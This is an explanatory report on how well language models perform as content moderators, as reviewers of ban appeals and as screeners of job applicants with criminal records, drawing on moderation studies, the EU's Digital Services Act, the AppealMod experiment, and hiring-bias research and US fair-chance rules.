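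Because harmful posts are rare, even a fairly accurate model can remove more safe posts than unsafe ones. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators judged 2.7% of random posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. Suppose a model catches 90% of unsafe posts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 random posts, it will flag about 24 of the 27 unsafe ones and 49 of the 973 safe ones. If every flagged post is removed, about two out of three removals will be wrong.

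Bluesky's existing moderation, which combines people and software, makes mistakes too. The same annotators found nothing unsafe in about 16% of the posts it had acted on. They also judged 35% of a set of "near-moderated" posts unsafe, although Bluesky had left them unlabelled.

Of two direct comparisons from 2025, one found a modest advantage for people and the other found no common tendency among models. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) examined content that advertisers would not want to appear beside. Human reviewers were more accurate overall, but in some categories Google's Gemini models found at least as large a share of the relevant content. The comparison may have favoured the reviewers, because a senior member of their own team checked their work.

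*Moderating Harm* (2025) compared GPT, Claude and Gemini with human reviewers on 5,080 YouTube comments. The models shared only 12 false alarms, meaning comments that all three flagged but the reviewers considered harmless. GPT's false alarms tended to involve emotional language and talk of mental health, while Claude's tended to involve sarcasm and exaggeration. If the models were all generally harsh on rude comments, their false alarms should have overlapped more.

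A model that raises few false alarms can still be a poor moderator. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general-purpose models wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average. Models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms but could miss more harmful content. One small general-purpose model with few false alarms let through a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools, which contained no slur.

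### Quotation, irony and reclaimed slurs

Whether a post that quotes an insult is acceptable depends on the poster's intention. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a model from the Chinese company MiniMax misjudged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations acknowledged the quotation but still condemned the post for repeating the phrase. This looks more like a rule that the words are unacceptable whatever the speaker means by them than like a misreading.

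*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes a criterion that depends on whether a post's author endorses what the post expresses. Models erred in both directions on this criterion, depending on the dataset. People agreed with each other less on it, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

Reclaimed slurs are harder still because their meaning depends on who is speaking. Members of the targeted group may use one to express pride or friendship. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. The posts came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), in which at least five members of the relevant community labelled each post.

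The systems' agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement. All of them did worst on the slur reclaimed by Black communities. WildGuard, a system designed for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the annotators had to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the task Chance and Chang set the models didn't include this assumption. The models are also old (GPT-4o is the best known). Still, a moderator who sees only the text of a post often doesn't know whether the author belongs to the group either.

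Better instructions improved some models' performance and worsened others'. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language does not break the rules, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model becoming more lenient towards both kinds of post.

### What Meta says about its own models

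Meta is moving much of its content moderation to language models. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that models have taken over half of all review requests from humans and should handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, models caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites the company's broader claim that its models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations.

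Averages like these can hide poor results on harassment, where intention matters more than it does for a fake login page. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, have urged the company to publish its tests. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues say in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

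Meta says that people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. If so, a person decides whether a banned user can return, even if a model decided that the user's post was harassment.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates both suspensions and complaints, with exemptions for small companies. In the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post *manifestly illegal* content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider each case individually and take into account at least:

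- how many such items the user posted in a given period
- what share of the user's posts they made up
- how serious the misuse was, including its consequences
- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it

Five illegal posts out of ten therefore look worse than five out of 5,000. The list doesn't mention apology or reform, but platforms must consider "all relevant facts and circumstances", so they could presumably take either into account.

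Article 23 doesn't cover a user who only breaks a platform's own rules, for example by being rude. Article 14 requires platforms to enforce those rules objectively and proportionately, and Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a suspension, whether under Article 23 or under the platform's own rules. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the user's conduct didn't warrant the penalty. This seems to help users whose bans were excessive more than users who deserved their bans and are now sorry.

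Article 20 also requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording leaves room for staff to supervise at a higher level, so a person may not read every complaint. A model could then read the appeals and recommend decisions, and its treatment of apologies would matter a great deal even with people formally in charge.

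Until recently, some users could not include an apology in their appeal. RTÉ reported that in October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that appeals on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and room for three supporting files to appeals against the removal or demotion of a post, according to *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) counts unjustified account suspensions among the unsolved problems.

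### What moderators look for in an appeal

The most detailed evidence on how people judge banned users dates from before chatbots were common. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) interviewed volunteer Reddit moderators, who can ban users from the communities they run. The moderators checked how a user behaved elsewhere on the site and looked for signs that the user had reflected on the offence, accepted responsibility and understood the rules. One asked for appeals of at least 200 words as a sign of good faith.

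Checking all this took far more effort than writing a one-line appeal. The researchers therefore built a system, AppealMod, that made users do more of the work:

1. A banned user sends an appeal. A bot hides it from the moderators and replies with a link to a form.
2. The user copies in the stated reason for the ban and explains the broken rule in their own words.
3. The user describes what they did, why they did it and how they might act differently in future.
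4. The user reads five comments and picks those that the community would allow.
5. The bot passes the appeal and the answers to the moderators, who make the decision.

Atreja and colleagues tested AppealMod for four months in 2022 on r/pics, a community with over 29 million members. They randomly assigned 880 users who appealed their bans to either AppealMod or the usual process.

| | Usual process | AppealMod |
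|---|---|---|
| Appeals sent | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

Moderators saw 70% fewer appeals but granted nearly as many. The form, which took a median of just under five minutes to complete, seems to have discouraged mainly people whose appeals were unlikely to succeed. But there were too few successful appeals to rule out a drop in the success rate from 11% to about 6%. Some deserving users may also have given up, for instance because they found it hard to write in English.

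Atreja and colleagues could predict fairly accurately from the wording of the first message which appeals moderators had granted. They trained a simple program on 6,543 older appeals, using only the words and two-word phrases in each, and it scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that gives equal weight to granted and refused appeals. Users whose first message looked promising were also more likely to complete the form.

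Apologetic wording may predict later conduct. In *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) studied 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block. Those who apologised were more likely to have the block lifted early and less likely to be blocked again. Longer blocks were no better than shorter ones at preventing new offences.

These are correlations, and the measure of apology was crude because it relied on matching certain phrases. The published examples include "forgive me if claims of lawyers are met with skepticism", which expresses little remorse. Even so, Wikipedia moderators who gave credit for apologies seem to have been responding to a real but imperfect signal.

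### A fluent apology from a banned user

Suppose a man spends a week posting insults under a woman's photographs, ignores a warning and receives a permanent ban. Two months later he sends a well-written apology. He names the rule he broke, admits he wanted to humiliate her, says he is ashamed and promises to leave her alone. The platform asks a language model whether to let him back.

None of the studies above tested a model on an appeal like this, so every step here is an inference, including those based on related findings.

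1. **Did he do it?** The platform has the posts, so his admission adds almost nothing. A model that treated it as new evidence of guilt, as some simulated jurors did, would punish him for being honest.
2. **Did he mean to hurt her?** The repeated insults and the ignored warning already suggest so. His admission makes the act look no better, but it does make his account more believable.
3. **Does he know the rule?** Whoever wrote the message does. A chatbot could have produced the explanation from the ban notice.
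4. **Is he remorseful?** The words fit remorse, but they also fit a wish to get the account back. Different models may read them differently, since stronger remorse made some simulated jurors more lenient and others harsher.
5. **Will he do it again?** This matters most for his return, and the message offers only a promise.

Other findings leave it unclear whether a model would grant or reject the man's appeal. Models have predicted harsher social reactions than people did, so they might reject it. But they also tend to side with whoever tells the story, and an appeal contains only his side. A model that also sees the insults and the woman's complaint should be less biased in his favor.

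Atreja and colleagues chose open questions because they thought regret would be harder to fake in writing than by ticking a box. They called such answers a "costly signal" because they take more effort to imitate. A chatbot removes most of that effort. One of the moderators they interviewed had foreseen a similar problem with automated decisions, where moderators learn less from asking the question once users know which answer works.

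The effect can be large. In an invented example, 100 banned users appeal. If they returned, 40 would behave well and 60 would not.

| | Good prospects who send a full apology | Bad prospects who send one | Share of apologisers who would behave well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chatbots | 24 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 80% |
| With chatbots | 36 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 43% |

Without chatbots, a full apology raises the chance that a user is a good prospect from 40% to 80%. The increase is only three percentage points when users have chatbots. Users are no less sincere than before, but a full apology is less informative because many insincere users can now send one too.

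A model reviewing an appeal could check the apology against the platform's record. This would be more useful than trying to detect chatbot text, since a remorseful person may also use a chatbot, especially if they write poorly or in a second language. If a banned user wrote that he had made "one bad joke", but the platform had removed 14 insults, the mismatch would count against him however well he wrote.

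His conduct would be even better evidence, for example if he had deleted the insults before the ban, corrected any false claims about the woman, or left her alone on other services and behaved well in other communities for two months. He should not have to contact her to prove that he is sorry, because an unwanted apology could continue the harassment.

A banned user has few chances to show good conduct on the platform. A limited return could give him some. For three months, for example, he could be allowed to post but not to reply to strangers or contact the woman. The decision would then depend less on his written appeal, though other users would face some risk.

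### A test with matched appeals

An operator could find out what makes a model more likely to grant an appeal by changing one part of the appeal at a time. It might start with 200 past harassment bans, remove names and write four versions of each appeal. The apology would be either plain or polished by a chatbot, with the same admissions and promises in both. The user's record since the ban would show either good conduct or further harassment elsewhere.

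Experienced moderators would each judge only one version of any case, and the model would judge each version in a new session. Both would see the original posts and the complaint, then choose between a full return, a limited return and a continued ban. Giving the model some appeals more than once would show how often its decision changes by chance.

The invented results below show the share of users allowed back in any form.

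| | Further harassment, plain apology | Further harassment, polished apology | Good conduct, plain apology | Good conduct, polished apology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators | 10% | 15% | 40% | 45% | 27.5% |
| First model | 5% | 10% | 35% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Second model | 10% | 40% | 15% | 45% | 27.5% |

The first model reinstates slightly fewer users than the moderators do, but it gives the same weight to a user's conduct and to the polish of the appeal. Lowering its threshold for reinstatement could correct most of the difference. The second model reinstates exactly as many users as the moderators do, but a polished appeal raises a user's chances by 30 percentage points and good conduct raises them by only five. An operator that compared only average reinstatement rates would choose the second model, even though it is the worse of the two.

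Polished writing may sway moderators as well as models, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a model is right. The operator could take appeals on which moderators disagree, give a random half of those users a limited return and count new violations over six months. Users who stayed banned would provide no record, as with prisoners denied parole, but the operator could still see whether apology or earlier conduct better predicted good behavior among those who returned.

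## Hiring people with a past offence

Remorse usually matters less when an employer considers an applicant with a criminal record than when a moderator reads a banned user's appeal. The employer mainly needs to know whether the person can do the work and whether hiring them would be too risky.

### How a past offence reaches a recruiter

An applicant may disclose a conviction on the application form or in an interview. A background-check company may report it, or a recruiter may find an old news story by searching for the applicant's name. A dismissal is harder to trace. It may come up in a reference, in the applicant's answer about why they left a job, or as an unexplained gap in the résumé.

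A language model can come across the information at any of these points, since employers can use models to screen résumés, summarise interviews and prepare hiring files. *AgentCIScope* (2026), a test of how AI assistants handle private information, includes an invented example in which an assistant has to send an engineering manager an update on an applicant, Julian Mercer. The assistant works from a file that also mentions a misdemeanour from 2017. The manager is allowed to see Mercer's qualifications but not his background check. The assistant is asked for a complete account, in the file's wording, of anything that affects where a candidate stands. If it took this literally, it would pass on the conviction, and Mercer could lose the job even though the assistant had made no judgement about him.

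Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, had committees of models playing recruiters and managers assess résumés that differed only in details such as a career break. The break made the models' private assessments more suspicious but caused no large difference in who got the job. The only explanations given for breaks were family, health and layoffs, so the study doesn't show how models treat a gap left by prison or a dismissal.

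Models might also be less likely to choose applicants who leave a question about convictions blank. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, found that when the question was about disability, models were less likely to choose people who declined to answer than people who said they had no disability.

### What human employers do

The best-known evidence on human employers comes from Milwaukee, where the sociologist Devah Pager sent two pairs of young men, one white and one black, to apply for 350 entry-level jobs (*The Mark of a Criminal Record*, 2003). The men in each pair had equivalent résumés, but one said he had served 18 months in prison for a cocaine offence. They took turns saying this so that differences in their manner wouldn't distort the result. The table shows how often employers called them back.

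| | No record | Prison record | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 34% | 17% | 50% |
| Black applicants | 14% | 5% | 64% |

White men with a prison record got more callbacks than black men without one. The white pair and the black pair applied to different employers, so comparisons between races are less exact than those within each pair. Pager et al. (2009), in *Sequencing Disadvantage*, sent matched teams to hundreds of low-wage jobs in New York City and again found that a record hurt black men more.

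These experiments varied whether an applicant had a record, but not what he had done to reform. A 1962 experiment that Pager describes suggests that the stigma can be hard to remove. Employers filling an unskilled hotel job were less likely to consider a man who had been tried for assault, even if the court had acquitted him and the judge had written a letter confirming it.

Newer evidence is more hopeful. In a field experiment published in 2023, the economists Zoë Cullen, Will Dobbie and Mitchell Hoffman asked businesses on an American staffing platform whether they would accept workers with a criminal record. About 39% would. The share rose above half when the researchers offered insurance against losses or a single piece of evidence about recent conduct, either a performance review from a previous job or a background check covering the past year.

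### How models respond to a conviction

No published study appears to compare how language models and human recruiters judge applicants who differ only in whether they have a conviction. The closest test uses *SocialStigmaQA* (2023), a set of questions covering 93 stigmatised traits or histories. In one question, the user has interviewed a candidate with a given stigma and asks, "Should I hire them?"

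Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, asked three small open models these questions. About 60% of the answers about people with stigmas the public sees as threatening, such as a criminal record or gang membership, were unfavourable, compared with 11% for sociodemographic traits such as old age.

The 60% figure averages over a whole group of stigmas and 37 situations, many of them unrelated to jobs, so it is not a rejection rate for applicants with records. The questions also give only the label, leaving out the offence, the date, the applicant's explanation and any sign of reform. A cautious recruiter might also say no given so little information, but no people answered the questions for comparison.

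More capable models can misuse a criminal record too. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) had models investigate simulated crimes by searching phone, payment and other records. Even some of the best models sometimes treated a criminal record as evidence that a person was involved. A worker hired despite an old conviction could therefore become the first suspect when stock goes missing.

Other findings point towards leniency. Most models in the kidney study declined to penalise a reformed patient. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared 29 models with human employers in earlier experiments. Employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses than other applicants, while the models selected them only about 6% less often. Models might also penalise a conviction less than employers do. But a conviction is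 sometimes relevant to a job, and developers have probably done less to discourage prejudice against ex-prisoners than against groups that discrimination law protects.

### What résumé tests show

Models can often tell which applicant is better qualified. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, wrote pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications and some extra ones. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better applicant in 96% of pairs, though other models did worse. When two applicants were equally qualified, models didn't reliably decline to choose between them.

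*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When the models compared two résumés, their choice depended partly on which came first. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found that a model gave weight to skills and experience, but also inferred more from some details than their direct relevance to the work justified.

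Racial bias has changed direction between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a name common among white Americans and the other had a name common among black Americans. The table shows how many percentage points more often the applicant with the white-sounding name got a callback.

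| | Gap in favour of white-sounding names |
|---|---|
| Large US employers, in an earlier field experiment | +1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (no clear difference from zero) |

If an employer audited GPT-3.5 and then switched to GPT-4o-mini, the new model's bias would be the opposite of what the audit found. Wang and colleagues also found that models favoured black applicants on average, and that this advantage was much larger in fine-tuned models than in their base versions. A new round of fine-tuning can therefore change the result even if the underlying model stays the same.

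A model's age doesn't reliably indicate whether its scores will differ by race, however. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment that tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on about 361,000 invented résumés and found a disadvantage for black men. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 real applications with the names removed, and general-purpose models still gave high scores to some racial groups much less often than to others. The groups' qualifications may have differed, and the researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing product. Still, an audit that only swaps names could miss such a disparity.

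None of these résumé studies included an applicant with a conviction. Employers in Milwaukee reacted more strongly to a conviction when the applicant was black, and a model could do the same even if it treats black and white applicants without records equally.

### Individualized assessment and the rules on hiring software

US federal law doesn't generally forbid private employers to reject someone because of a conviction. But a blanket ban can amount to illegal discrimination if it excludes some racial groups more than others and the job doesn't justify it. In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces this law, therefore advised employers to make an individualized assessment, which means considering the particular person and job before rejecting anyone. The main factors are:

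- how serious the offence was
- how much time has passed since the offence or the end of the sentence
- what the job involves
- what evidence there is of rehabilitation, such as steady work, training or references

The applicant should also have a chance to respond, because a background report may be wrong or leave out something important.

The guidance has never had the force of law, and federal enforcement has weakened. In 2019, in a case brought by Texas, an appeals court barred the EEOC from treating it as binding. The guidance is based on the principle that a policy can be illegal if it harms one group more than another, even without intent to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Applicants themselves can still sue employers. State and city rules now matter more, and *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (2026)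 calls for better enforcement of them.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| California's Fair Chance Act | Most employers may ask about convictions only after a conditional job offer. Before withdrawing the offer, they must make an individualized assessment and give the applicant at least five business days to respond. |
| California's rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025 | Discrimination law applies to hiring software, and employers must keep the related records for four years. |
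| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools need a yearly independent bias audit. They must publish a summary and give applicants ten business days' notice. |
| The EU's AI Act | Hiring systems count as high-risk. Duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and telling applicants about the system. |

The EU duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, but Fortune (2026) reported the original date in May 2026, so employers need to check which date applies.

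California's Fair Chance Act is the only one of these four rules written for people with convictions. New York's audit covers race and sex, and *Pramana* (2026) describes it as a test of selection rates by protected category. A tool that rejected everyone with a record would show up in the audit only if it also produced a racial gap. The law requires employers to publish such a gap but doesn't require them to close it.

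A racial gap can disappear when an auditor pools results from different jobs. Suppose a tool passes 40% of black applicants and 60% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If each group's applicants split evenly between the two kinds of job, the pooled rate is 50% for both groups. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports a real case involving a screening tool that isn't a language model. The pooled results showed no racial disparity large enough to be a warning sign under US law, yet 26% of black applicants had applied for positions where the tool disadvantaged their group. According to Fortune, New York's official guidance appears to tell auditors to pool results in this way.

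### A theft nine years ago

At 23, Tom stole two phones from the shop where he worked. He lost his job and pleaded guilty to theft. He is now 32 and has worked steadily for eight years, the last five in a supermarket depot, where his supervisor has never had a problem with him. He applies for a job packing orders in a warehouse. (Tom is invented, and the reasoning below is an inference from the guidance, not a test result.)

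An employer could give a language model Tom's file and ask whether he is an honest person. The question doesn't mention the job, so the model has to judge how much a theft at 23 reveals about a man of 32. It might call the theft a betrayal of trust or write warmly about second chances. Pilot studies of offenders found both tendencies, with high risk scores in one task and a bias towards rehabilitation in another, so Tom's result could depend largely on how the employer phrases the question.

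The employer could instead ask the model to set out the evidence on each factor:

1. **The offence.** Tom stole two phones and hurt nobody. But he stole from his employer, which is more relevant here than shoplifting would be.
2. **The time since.** Nine years have passed without another conviction.
3. **The job.** He would handle goods that he could steal, but alongside other people and with regular stock checks. The conviction would matter more if he were to work alone at night with the keys.
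4. **Rehabilitation.** For five years he has worked around goods that he could have stolen. This is the best evidence in the file, because the new job involves the same temptation.

Together, these facts favour hiring him. A theft last year, with no work since, could justify refusing him the same job. The second approach also lets Tom correct mistakes. If the background report wrongly dated the theft to last year, he could point out the error, but he could say little against a verdict that he seems dishonest.

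An employer who gives a model a list of factors also has to decide in advance how much each should count, for example by specifying which jobs involve enough unsupervised access to make an old theft relevant. Otherwise the model could judge Tom's character first and then fill in the list to match. Models also tended to follow legal rules rigidly when told to apply the law, so a badly chosen cut-off, such as no theft within ten years, could exclude Tom regardless of what he had done since.

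Under California's rules, the employer wouldn't ask about the conviction until it had made Tom a conditional offer, so a model that ranks applicants shouldn't see it. A person could then make the final decision using the model's summary of the evidence, but that would not be a complete safeguard. In an experiment reported by the University of Washington (2025), 528 people chose between equally qualified applicants of different races using simulated AI recommendations, and their choices tended to reproduce the bias in the recommendations.

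A statistical model could estimate how likely Tom is to offend again. *Safe to Hire* (2026) describes one built from the criminal records of people in seven US states. It did better than some existing approaches, but problems of fairness and practical use remain. Like GPT-5's predictions from parole transcripts, such an estimate covers only risk. The general risk that Tom will reoffend also differs from the risk that he will steal from this warehouse. The hiring decision can also change his risk of reoffending. According to *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination*, former prisoners who find work are significantly less likely to come into contact with the criminal justice system again.

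### Leniency and fairness between applicants

A model that recommends every applicant doesn't help an employer choose between them. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models acted as human resources managers, and none rated any candidate "Not Recommended". GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate. Such a model would recommend Tom, but it would recommend someone who stole last month just as strongly.

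Leniency can widen the gap between black and white applicants with the same record. Suppose a model replaced the employers in Pager's experiment and doubled the callback rate for everyone with a conviction. White men with a record would go from 17% to 34%, the same rate as white men without one. Black men with a record would go from 5% to 10%, still below the 14% for black men without one. Both groups with records would be better off, but the gap between them would grow from 12 to 24 percentage points.

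With only one vacancy, leniency towards Tom can also disadvantage another applicant. An employer can stop counting his conviction against him without giving him extra credit for having reformed. That extra credit could put him ahead of an equally qualified applicant who had never stolen anything. Without it, the two would be tied, and the employer would need a fair way to choose, such as a work trial or a random draw. It shouldn't leave the choice to a model if nobody has checked how the model decides between equally qualified applicants.
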